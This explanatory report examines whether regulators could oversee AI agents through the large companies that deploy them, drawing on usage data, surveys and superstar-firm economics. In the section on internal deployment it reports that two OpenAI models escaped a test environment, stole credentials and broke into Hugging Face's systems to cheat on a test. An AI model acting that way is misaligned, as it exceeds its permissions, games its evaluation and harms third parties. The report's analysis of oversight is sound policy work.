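# Overseeing AI agents through the large companies that deploy them

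## What is an AI agent, and who could be made responsible for overseeing it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as databases, code or payment systems, with limited human approval of each step. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models that power the best-known agents. Many more companies, some of them very large, use agents in their own business. *Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of the delivery company FedEx, which is building a workforce of agents and wants AI to be part of most of its core workflows by 2028.

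Laws on the most advanced AI deal mainly with the companies that train it. A regulator could also try to oversee agents through the companies that use them most, much as bank supervisors oversee lending through the banks. This approach is attractive if a few dozen firms account for most of what agents do, because a regulator can get to know that many firms. It is much less attractive if the harm arises outside those firms, or if they cannot prevent it.

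### From chatbot to agent

European law has no definition of an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that people use the term for different kinds of software, but that the EU's AI Act still applies to agents through its general definitions of AI systems and models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which publishes voluntary guidance for companies, also finds no consensus on a definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists some common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

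Chatbots and AI agents both run on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a great deal of it. As Smith and colleagues describe the difference, a chatbot returns its text and waits for the next prompt, so a traveller who gets an itinerary from it still has to do the booking. An agent can go on to search the booking sites, compare prices with the traveller's known preferences and buy the tickets with a stored card.

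The traveller has handed over, among other things, the choice of means. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human, from solution autonomy, which the human grants to the agent. But nobody can write down everything they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the problem to an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify every contingency and the agent may therefore pursue something slightly different from what the designer meant.

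*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with the goal of making a profit. Claude sourced products and adjusted stock well enough, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the losses built up over many small decisions, so an inspector looking for one faulty output would have struggled.

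Tools let an AI system turn text into action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists database queries, web requests, code execution, email and messaging among them. Anthropic's 2026 study of how its customers use agents defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition is easy to apply to usage data, but it is broad enough to include both a program that makes one database query and one that runs a department, so anyone counting agents should know which definition the count uses.

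The steps matter because nobody fixes them in advance. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task, so the significance of one step depends on the steps before it. Reading a customer's medical file and emailing an outside repairer may each be routine, but sending the email straight after reading the file could be a data breach.

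The organisation running the agent also delegates permissions to it. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (which systems it can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them) from its autonomy (how far it can decide for itself how to proceed). People may approve every action, only significant ones, or only critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest level of involvement, they only observe, and perhaps audit the record afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adjust to the risk in fields such as healthcare.

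AI systems can be agents to different degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and point out that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. They warn that a rule that ignores these differences of degree risks being too strict for some agents and too loose for others.

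### An invented example: the claims agent

Suppose a large insurer uses an agent to settle claims. The figures in this example are invented. The agent handles 10,000 claims a day and takes about 20 actions on each. It reads customer records, and it pays claims of up to $5,000 without staff approval.

A driver reports a cracked windscreen. The agent opens the claim, finds the policy and checks that it was in force on the day. It reads the driver's earlier claims, compares the repair bill with typical prices and asks for a missing photograph. Then it works out the payment after the excess, sends it and writes to the driver. Some of these steps take more than one action. For a bill of $6,000, the agent would prepare everything and pass the case to a claims handler.

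The agent therefore takes about 200,000 actions a day. If every claim were at the limit, it could pay out $50 million a day without human approval, though ordinary claims would total far less. Checking each action for 30 seconds would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight hours each. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. The insurer has to rely instead on limits, automatic checks and samples.

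Small errors are harder to catch. If the agent misread one kind of repair bill and overpaid one claim in ten by $200, the insurer would lose $200,000 a day, though no single payment would look strange.

### Who knows what, and who can stop it

Several companies are involved in building, running and using an agent like this. In the simplest version of the example, the insurer buys the claims agent from a software company, which built it on a developer's language model and runs it on a cloud platform. The table shows what each company would normally know and be able to do.

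| Role | Knows | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained and tested, and its known failure modes | The model's behaviour, for all customers at once | Access to the model |
| Agent product maker | How the model, instructions and tools fit together, and faults that recur among its customers | Instructions, default permissions, built-in checks | A feature, a version or the whole product |
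| Cloud or software platform | Log-ins, traffic and connections, but seldom whether a payment was correct | Identity checks, access rules, logging options | An account or a connection |
| Deployer (the insurer) | Its policies, customers, losses and complaints, and the job it has given the agent | The $5,000 limit, the records within reach, the cases that go to staff | A payment, the agent's access or the whole deployment |
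| End user (a claims handler) | The case on the screen | A request or a draft decision | One claim, if the software allows it |

"Developer" can mean the organisation that trains the underlying model or the one that builds the agent product, and EU law calls the organisation that places a system on the market the "provider". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own operations. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority". Reed and colleagues instead reserve "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model, and call a firm like the insurer the "user". They also add a role missing from the table, the recipient, who is affected by the agent's action but has no part in producing it, as with the driver with the cracked windscreen.

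No single party in the table knows about all the risks. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may never learn of a risk that arises early in it. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way separately built parts interact, and appear only once the agent is at work. Reed and colleagues draw on an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability only makes sense where one body has both knowledge and control. For the claims agent, the developer might know that its model misreads a certain kind of table, but only the insurer would know that half its repairers send their bills in that form.

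Developers also lack information about how their models are deployed. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on the particular tools and workplace, so some risk has to be managed in deployment. Developers do see some of what their customers' agents do. But when Anthropic studied that activity, it looked at individual tool calls, each a single request by the model to use a tool, and did not try to infer how customers had put their agents together. A tool call can show that an agent paid a driver without showing whether the driver was owed the money.

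Regulators have some reason to hold the deployer responsible, because it sets the agent's permissions and can withdraw them. But the deployer cannot repair the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some protections, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably when built into the model than when added separately to every product that uses it.

A company already answers for employees whose minds it cannot inspect, but Reed and colleagues doubt that agents are comparable. An agent may mistake correlation for cause, its tolerance for risk may be very different from its owner's, and its account of its own reasoning is not reliable evidence of how it reached a decision. They would still give the regulated firm primary responsibility, and would add duties for its suppliers in proportion to what each contributes, knows, controls and could prevent.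 This seems more workable than excusing the insurer, which would leave nobody in charge of the $5,000 limit, or making it solely responsible, which would include faults it had no way of finding.

### When one company has two roles

In practice, the roles in this chain can overlap. IMDA notes that a company that builds its own agents and then uses them is both system provider and deployer. One of its case studies is the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose engineers use a coding agent built by Tencent's cloud division. Large firms have the staff and money to build their own agents, so the firms a regulator would most want to treat as deployers are often makers of agents as well.

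The roles merge most completely at the companies that train the models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. This can include unreleased models, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). According to Kwon and Casper, developers often run such systems with fewer safeguards and wider access than any customer would get, including the ability to change experimental code and start training new models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of this activity as limited. Pistillo considers it still an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment.

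A plan that relies on customers to oversee agents can miss harm that occurs while a developer is testing its own models. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment, stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Smith and colleagues list this among a growing number of incidents with agents. OpenAI was running the models itself, so there was no customer, such as an insurer or bank, to oversee them. Rules for large deployers would have covered this case only if they counted OpenAI as a large deployer.

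A customer can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the AI Act treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company could meet the last condition by using a general office agent to decide who gets a place on a vocational course. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documents, information about known failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

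Retraining the underlying model has a separate, higher threshold. According to *General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, discusses a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training. An insurer that adjusts a model on its old claims files would normally use far less.

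### The question in three parts

A large deployer, in what follows, is a deployer big enough, by its size or by its use of agents, for a rule to single it out. No law yet defines the term. The case for overseeing agents through such firms depends on three separate questions:

1. Is the use of agents concentrated, so that a small number of deployers account for a large share of it?
2. Are the effects concentrated in the same firms, both the economic gains and losses and the harm to people outside?
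3. Can those firms prevent the harms that matter most, with the knowledge and the controls they have?

Use leaves records, so a developer can count the output tokens (the units of text or code that a model generates) for each of its customers. But token counts are a poor guide to consequences. A software company's coding agents might generate fifty times as many tokens as the insurer's claims agent, while the company's engineers review every change before it reaches a customer. The software company would rank far above the insurer by use, but below it by money paid out without human approval.

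The concentration of effects in a few companies also does not establish who can prevent harm. Suppose the insurer used more agents and caused more harm than any other company in its country. If the harm came from a payment limit set too high, the insurer could lower the limit the same day. If it came from a fault in the model, the insurer could switch the agent off or send more cases to staff, but the fault would remain at every other company using the model, large or small.

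Overseeing AI agents through large deployers can prevent a much smaller share of harm than those deployers' share of use suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that large deployers account for 80% of all use, that 50% of the harm arises in their operations, and that they can prevent 40% of that harm. Oversight through them could then prevent at most 20% of all harm (0.5 × 0.4), regardless of their share of use.

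## How concentrated is the use of AI agents among companies?

To oversee agents through the companies that use them most, a regulator would need to know how many companies that is. Economists and AI developers have published a good deal about business use of AI, but their figures measure three different things:

- the adoption rate, which is the share of companies that use AI at all;
- the depth of use, which is how much each worker or active user does with it, often counted in output tokens;
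- the top companies' share, which is how much of all use takes place at the companies with the highest totals.

Only the top companies' share of total use shows directly how few companies a regulator would have to reach. Adoption and depth both affect that share, because a company's total use is its number of active users multiplied by the output per user. A small firm with high output per user can therefore rank near the top for depth but account for little of the total.

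### How many companies use AI

The broadest evidence comes from the US Census Bureau, which added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and early 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

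The Census rate rises from 18% to 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. The table applies rounded adoption rates of 35% and 18% to those shares.

| Firm size | Share of firms | Share of workers | Assumed adoption rate | Adds to firm-weighted rate | Adds to employment-weighted rate |
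|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more employees | 0.9% | 56.2% | 35% | 0.3 points | 19.7 points |
| Fewer than 250 | 99.1% | 43.8% | 18% | 17.8 points | 7.9 points |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | about 18% | about 28% |

The large firms barely affect the firm-weighted rate because there are so few of them, but they account for most of the employment-weighted rate. The assumed 35% is close to the Census figure that *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites for firms of that size, which was 35.3% in March 2026. The actual employment-weighted rate is 32%, higher than the table's 28%, probably because firms with many thousands of workers adopt AI more often than firms with 300.

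Under the table's assumptions, about 70% of employees at AI-using firms work at firms with at least 250 employees. That is highly concentrated, but the group is still large. In the Census sample of 1.2 million businesses, 0.9% would be more than 10,000 companies, far more than the few dozen a regulator could get to know.

Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. Between November 2025 and January 2026, research teams in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia asked nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers the same questions. According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, 69% of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

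Allen attributes much of the gap between the executive survey's US figure of 78% and the Census Bureau's 18% to which firms were surveyed and how the results were weighted. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27.4% of the executive survey's US responses, compared with 2.2% of the Census survey's. The executive survey also weights its US rate by employment, but doing the same to the Census figure raises it only to 32%, so weighting cannot explain the whole gap.

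Allen suggests some other reasons. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and firms that answered the older question may still leave out casual use. Around 10% of Census respondents say they do not know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The Census rate is probably the more useful of the two for a regulator, because a company whose staff occasionally draft a letter with a chatbot has little worth inspecting. But even the Census rate is too broad to measure the use of agents. The Bureau's examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm with no agents can count as a user.

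Yu and colleagues applied a stricter test to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large listed US companies. They used a language model to score what each company wrote about AI in its annual report to the securities regulator, where false statements on important matters are illegal. In 2025, 11% of the companies had integrated AI deeply into their business, and another 10% were using it in production. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of the deep adopters.

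Eleven per cent of the index is about 55 companies, a manageable number. But annual reports cover every kind of AI, including AI built into the products a company sells, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how much AI any company used.

### Large companies and heavy users

Usage records can show more than surveys. In August 2026 OpenAI released two studies of its business customers. In one, *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined records from January 2024 to March 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that a company buys and administers centrally. To study company size, they matched customers to US public companies and took a random sample of the matches to avoid disclosing commercial information. This gave them usage data for 417 companies, and they compared adopters with 11,784 other public companies that had no matching account.

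The adopters were much larger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424 for non-adopters. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt, or 11.3 points when Chatterji and colleagues ranked companies within their own industry. These are differences in likelihood within the study, so they do not give the share of America's largest companies that use the product. A "non-adopter" may have bought AI from one of OpenAI's rivals. Because every company in the comparison is publicly listed, the result may not hold for start-ups and small private firms.

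Among companies that had adopted, however, larger ones had fewer weekly users, messages and output tokens per employee. Chatterji and colleagues do not report a similar decline in messages per active user, which suggests that usage per employee is lower because a smaller share of staff use the product, not because each user is less active.

A large company can use AI agents less per employee than a smaller one and still use them more in total. For example, if a company with 50,000 employees generates half as many tokens per employee as a company with 5,000, it still generates five times as many tokens overall.

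These findings mostly concern chat, because up to March 2026 ChatGPT and related non-agentic tools generated the overwhelming majority of the output that Chatterji and colleagues measured. Agents soon became much more important. The second study, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, reports that by June Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and, increasingly, other office work. Its tasks are long and generate a lot of text, so the 64% reflects task length as well as how often people used it. It is still unclear whether large companies also use agents less per employee.

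*Enterprise signals* also measures how heavily companies use AI. Each month OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) had put leading firms at twice the usual level in December 2025, but it counted messages per seat, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

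OpenAI ranks firms by tokens per active user, so the top tenth are not necessarily the biggest companies. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that the gap appears across company sizes. A software studio with 40 staff can be in the top tenth while a global bank is in the middle of the ranking. If the studio had 30 active users, each generating 8.3 times as many tokens as each of the bank's 20,000, the bank would still generate about 80 times as many tokens in total. OpenAI also draws up a new ranking every month, so the top firms in June may not be the same as those in January.

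The figure of 8.3 is compatible with almost any degree of concentration. Suppose that the other nine-tenths of customers all use AI at the typical rate. The top tenth's share of all tokens then depends on how many active users its firms have:

| Active users at a top-tenth firm, compared with other firms | Top tenth's share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 8% |
| The same number | 48% |
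| Ten times as many | 90% |

OpenAI could replace these invented cases with a real figure, since it holds both numbers for every customer.

There is better evidence that agent use is concentrated among individual people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex records up to 11 June 2026. In the last four weeks of those records, 17.3% of people with business accounts used Codex, but it generated 63.3% of all output tokens from those accounts. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex generated 88.3% of the group's tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, because many engineers did not use it at all and those who did generated so many tokens with it.

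Johnston and colleagues do not break the totals down by company, so their figures don't show whether these heavy users work for a few companies or are spread across all large engineering departments. The figures also only approximate agent use, since about 40% of exchanges with Codex involved no external tool, while 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT did involve one.

Some of the heaviest reported users of AI agents work at OpenAI. Nearly 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in a single week. About two-thirds of users with business accounts elsewhere never ran more than one at a time. A list of OpenAI's top customers would leave out OpenAI, so a regulator would have to count its internal deployment separately.

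### The share held by the biggest customers

No AI developer appears to have published what share of its total agent use comes from its top customers. Several published statistics are easy to mistake for that figure.

Other companies' software calls Anthropic's models through its API. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sampled one million API exchanges from August 2025 and sorted them by task. The least-used 80% of task categories accounted for 10.5% of use. The Gini coefficient was 0.86, on a scale where 0 means every category has an equal share and 1 means a single category accounts for all use.

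This is very high concentration across tasks, such as debugging software, rather than across customers. If a thousand companies used Claude equally, and only for debugging, all use would be concentrated in one task, but each company would account for only 0.1% of it.

Revenue is a reasonable but rough proxy for use. Most of Anthropic's revenue, about $3.8 billion, came from customers who pay by usage, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). The proxy is rough because a token from one model can cost more than a token from another. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, cites Reuters in reporting from a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of the company's nearly $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each.

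The two customers that account for a quarter of revenue may not be deployers. Some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though 程 treats this as speculation. Both are coding tools sold to programmers at other companies. If the guess is right, the two customers make agent products, and the deployers are the many companies whose programmers use them. A regulator could then supervise both customers closely and still have no contact with the companies where the agents are used.

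Sales through cloud platforms cause a similar problem. 金融界 reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales reached customers through Amazon and Google, which also collect payment on its behalf. To find the largest deployers, a regulator would probably have to add up each company's use across the records of developers, product makers and cloud platforms.

A count of big customers is even less informative. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Together they must spend at least $1 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was by then about $47 billion, so from this count alone we can conclude only that these customers account for at least about 2% of it.

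The most extreme figure in circulation comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, which found that 1% of hiring firms placed almost 90% of AI-related job advertisements in the United States in 2025. Some of this concentration reflects size, because an employer that advertises thousands of jobs has far more chances to mention AI than one that advertises two. A company can also use agents without hiring anyone to build them. The insurer in the earlier example bought its claims agent from a software company and might never advertise an AI job. Indeed counted only 5.7% of firms as adopters in late 2025, about a third of the Census rate, because it required at least one job advertisement that mentioned AI.

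### Unsanctioned use and late adopters

Some use of AI at work never appears in a company's records, because employees may use AI without their employer's approval or knowledge. This is often called unsanctioned use or "shadow AI". In the Census survey, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. The difference does not measure unsanctioned use exactly, because some firms adopt AI in a business function without any workers using it for their own tasks. But Bonney and colleagues conclude that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it.

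Allen thinks unsanctioned use is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between surveys, because so many executives already report that their firms use AI. It could still affect measures of concentration, because the manager who answers a survey may not know about it, and an employee's personal account does not appear under the employer's name in a developer's data. Chatterji and colleagues leave out personal accounts.

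Johnston and colleagues count personal accounts separately. Fewer than 1% of their active users used Codex, but it generated 16.5% of the accounts' output tokens, and much of the activity was software development. Some of these users must be freelancers or hobbyists, but others are presumably employees doing their employer's work. If an employee of the insurer ran a personal agent on its claims files, OpenAI would record an individual user, and the insurer might have no record.

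Concentration will also change as more companies adopt AI. According to Chatterji and colleagues, output from ChatGPT Enterprise grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but only about fourfold among the companies that were already customers in June 2025. Those companies' share of total output therefore fell from 100% to a little under 60%.

New adopters are not necessarily small firms. On Indeed's measure, adoption between 2018 and 2025 quadrupled among the smallest third of firms, from 0.3% to 1.3%, and doubled among the largest third, to 11.1%, so the gap in percentage points grew. British official data show a similar pattern. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, found that adoption among firms with 250 or more employees rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. Adoption among firms with fewer than 50 employees rose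 much less, to 26%.

However, Allen finds that the smallest American firms adopt AI more often than expected from their size alone. Allen also cites research showing that younger firms, which tend to be small, are active users.

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, compares the present gap to the early internet, when some companies surged ahead and the rest followed once the gains were clear. He also cautions that high token use does not necessarily mean higher productivity (Capelouto, 2026, *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*). If agents spread as the internet did, the top companies' share of use should eventually fall. OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2026 show the gap in depth of use widening instead, but they cover only five months and do not follow the same companies from month to month.

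## Do AI's economic effects run through a few large firms?

How much a company uses AI agents doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects the economy, so a regulator would also need to know whether a few firms account for most of the effects.

The economic theory of superstar firms explains how a few highly productive companies that take a large share of their industry's sales can drive a national trend. If AI helps such firms most, a regulator could find much of AI's economic effect by looking at them.

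### How sales shift to superstar firms

A firm's labour share is its labour costs divided by its value added, which is its sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. In recent decades, labour's share of national income has fallen in the United States and many other countries. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that this happened mainly because sales moved towards firms that already had low labour shares, while the typical firm's labour share changed little.

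In this argument, a more productive firm has lower costs, so it can charge less than its rivals, win more customers and still keep a higher markup (the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit). In the simplest version of the model, a firm's labour share is α/m, where α reflects how much production relies on labour and m is the markup. If α is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1.2 has a labour share of 50%, and one with a markup of 1.5 has 40%.

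Foreign competition might then give the productive firms a bigger advantage, as might websites that make prices easy to compare or software that is expensive to build but cheap to extend to another thousand shops. Autor and colleagues mention Walmart, whose systems for tracking stock and deliveries would arguably have been out of reach for smaller competitors. As sales move to such firms, the industry's labour share falls.

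Tougher competition also lowers each firm's markup, which raises its labour share, so the total labour share can rise or fall. In the model it falls only if productivity is very unevenly spread among firms, so answering the question requires data.

Autor and colleagues studied six sectors that account for about 80% of US employment and GDP. They used the Economic Census, which covers every business location in those sectors, at five-year intervals from 1982 to 2012. Sales became more concentrated on average. In retail, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points every five years. The labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. When they measured concentration by employees instead of sales, its link with the labour share disappeared, because superstar firms often have high sales and relatively few workers.

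### A two-firm example

Suppose an industry has only two firms. Firm A pays 40% of its value added to workers and Firm B pays 70%. At first they are the same size, so the industry's labour share is 55%. Then A invests in better software, cuts its prices and grows until it produces 80% of the industry's value added. The industry's labour share falls to 46% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%), although neither firm's labour share has changed.

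Autor and colleagues separate the two kinds of change with a formula for the industry's labour share, S:

S = S̄ + Σ(ωᵢ − ω̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)

Here Sᵢ is one firm's labour share and ωᵢ is its share of the industry's value added. The bars mark simple averages, in which every firm counts equally. The first term changes when the average firm's labour share changes. The second term becomes more negative when firms with low labour shares make up more of the industry. The table applies the formula to the two firms and adds a case in which both firms' labour shares also rise.

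| | A's labour share | B's labour share | A's share of value added | Industry labour share | Change in the average firm | Shift between firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 70% | 50% | 55% | | |
| A grows | 40% | 70% | 80% | 46% | 0 | −9 points |
| A grows and both labour shares rise | 42% | 72% | 80% | 48% | +2 points | −9 points |

The real data look much like the example. In US manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16.1 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. The change at the average surviving firm accounts for 2.9 points of the fall, and shifts among surviving firms account for 13.2. Closures lowered the share by 5.1 points, and new firms raised it by about the same amount. Retail resembles the last row of the table. Payroll as a share of sales rose by 4.4 points at the average surviving retailer but fell by 0.9 points across the whole sector.

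Kehrig and Vincent, in *The micro-level anatomy of the labor share decline*, also find that value added moved towards manufacturing plants with low labour shares. But they attribute this to plants whose labour shares fell as they grew, not to superstars growing faster. The formula can give the same result under either account. If A and B had both started with labour shares of 55%, and A's had fallen to 40% as it grew while B's rose to 70%, the result would again be no change in the average firm and a shift of 9 points.

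A regulator could list the most important firms in advance if Autor and colleagues are right that those firms are already unusually productive. But if Kehrig and Vincent are right, an early list would miss firms that become important later.

Superstar firms lead their own industries, and Autor and colleagues divided the economy into 676 industries. The top four firms in each would fill about 2,700 places, which would amount to over 2,000 companies because some lead in more than one industry. A regulator could reach most of AI's effect through a few dozen firms only if the effect were concentrated across the whole economy as well as within each industry.

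### When one company can move the whole economy

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) shows why good and bad years at individual firms may not cancel out, although economists have often assumed they do. Firms are extremely unequal in size, and the small ones can't offset a bad year at the largest. If an economy instead had a million firms of equal size, each with output that fluctuated independently by 12% a year, total output would fluctuate by only 0.012%, because the fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the number of firms.

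The Herfindahl index measures this inequality by adding up the squares of each firm's share of the total. If a hundred firms each produce 1%, the index is 0.01. If one firm produces half of everything and fifty others produce 1% each, the index is 0.255. The largest firm contributes 0.25 of that, because squaring gives more weight to larger shares.

Gabaix uses the square root of the index, h. If all firms are equally volatile and their shocks are independent, then:

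volatility of total output = volatility of a single firm × h

If each firm has a volatility of 12%, the hundred equal firms would produce a fluctuation of 1.2%, and the economy with one dominant firm would produce about 6%. For the United States in 2008, Gabaix calculates an h of 5.3%, using each firm's sales relative to GDP. The formula then gives annual productivity fluctuations of about 0.63%, which the usual knock-on effects could enlarge to the size of ordinary business cycles. Shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in GDP growth. Smaller countries can depend even more on one company. In 2000, Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth.

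The result assumes that a large firm is as volatile, in percentage terms, as a small one. For instance, when Walmart opens new supermarkets, they do well or badly along with the old ones. AI agents could well strengthen this effect, since a retailer that uses the same pricing agent in every shop would repeat the agent's mistakes in all of them.

The other assumption, that shocks are independent, fits AI less well. Suppose thousands of firms use agents built on the same model, and an update makes the model worse at arithmetic. All of them would suffer at once, so the losses would not cancel out even if the firms were all small. A regulator who watched only the 100 largest firms would see part of the damage, but the cause would be at the developer.

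Gabaix's result also concerns year-to-year fluctuations. A large firm can cause many of these fluctuations without benefiting most from a new technology, so it takes separate evidence to show whether AI follows the superstar pattern.

### AI, firm growth and concentration

The best-known evidence that AI favours large firms predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used online résumés to measure the share of AI specialists in each listed US company's workforce, then compared the change in that share between 2010 and 2018 with the change in the company's size. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share, a common yardstick for a sizeable difference between firms, went with 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more in employment.

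Firms may hire more AI specialists because they are already growing. To account for this, Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. When demand for AI graduates rose, these companies could hire them more easily, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, and they also grew faster. The link between AI and growth was much stronger among firms that were already large in 2010. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

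This fits the superstar theory so far, but the way the firms grew fits it less well. Babina and colleagues found more new products and trademarks but no rise in sales per worker, as sales and employment grew at almost the same rate. In Autor's theory, a superstar firm needs relatively little labour for its sales.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened to particular tasks between 2010 and 2023. They extracted descriptions of AI projects from the résumés of the people who built them, then matched each project to similar tasks in other jobs at the same firm. In one example, an AI developer at JPMorgan worked on credit risk models, and the closest match was a credit analyst's task of reporting on loan risk.

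Firms then wanted less of the work that AI could do. If a job's tasks were on average one standard deviation more exposed to AI, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. Two things offset much of the loss. When AI took over only a few of a job's tasks, workers could spend more time on the rest. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, so they hired more people overall. The best-paid jobs were the most exposed, but their share of total employment rose slightly because they were more common at adopting firms. Food preparation jobs had little exposure, but their share fell because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly.

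Hampole and colleagues attribute about 14% of the differences in growth between occupations to AI. Roughly half of this comes from changes within firms and half from differences in how much AI employers used. Growth at adopting firms therefore accounted for a good part of the effect, as the superstar theory would suggest. But adopters are a much larger group than superstars, and the split is by occupation, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the largest firms.

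More recent data suggest that AI's link with concentration has weakened. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, compared industries by the rise in the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, when that rise was one standard deviation larger, the top firm's share of industry sales grew by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Both figures are correlations among listed companies.

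Their explanation depends on the cost of getting started. A firm has to reorganise its work and train its staff before AI is any use, so at first only large firms find adoption worthwhile. When AI becomes cheaper, two things happen:

- Large firms that already use AI cut their costs further and take more of the market.
- Some smaller firms start to use AI and win customers back.

In the model, the first effect is stronger until about 15% of firms use AI, and then the second is stronger. The US Census Bureau puts adoption at about 18%, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from now on.

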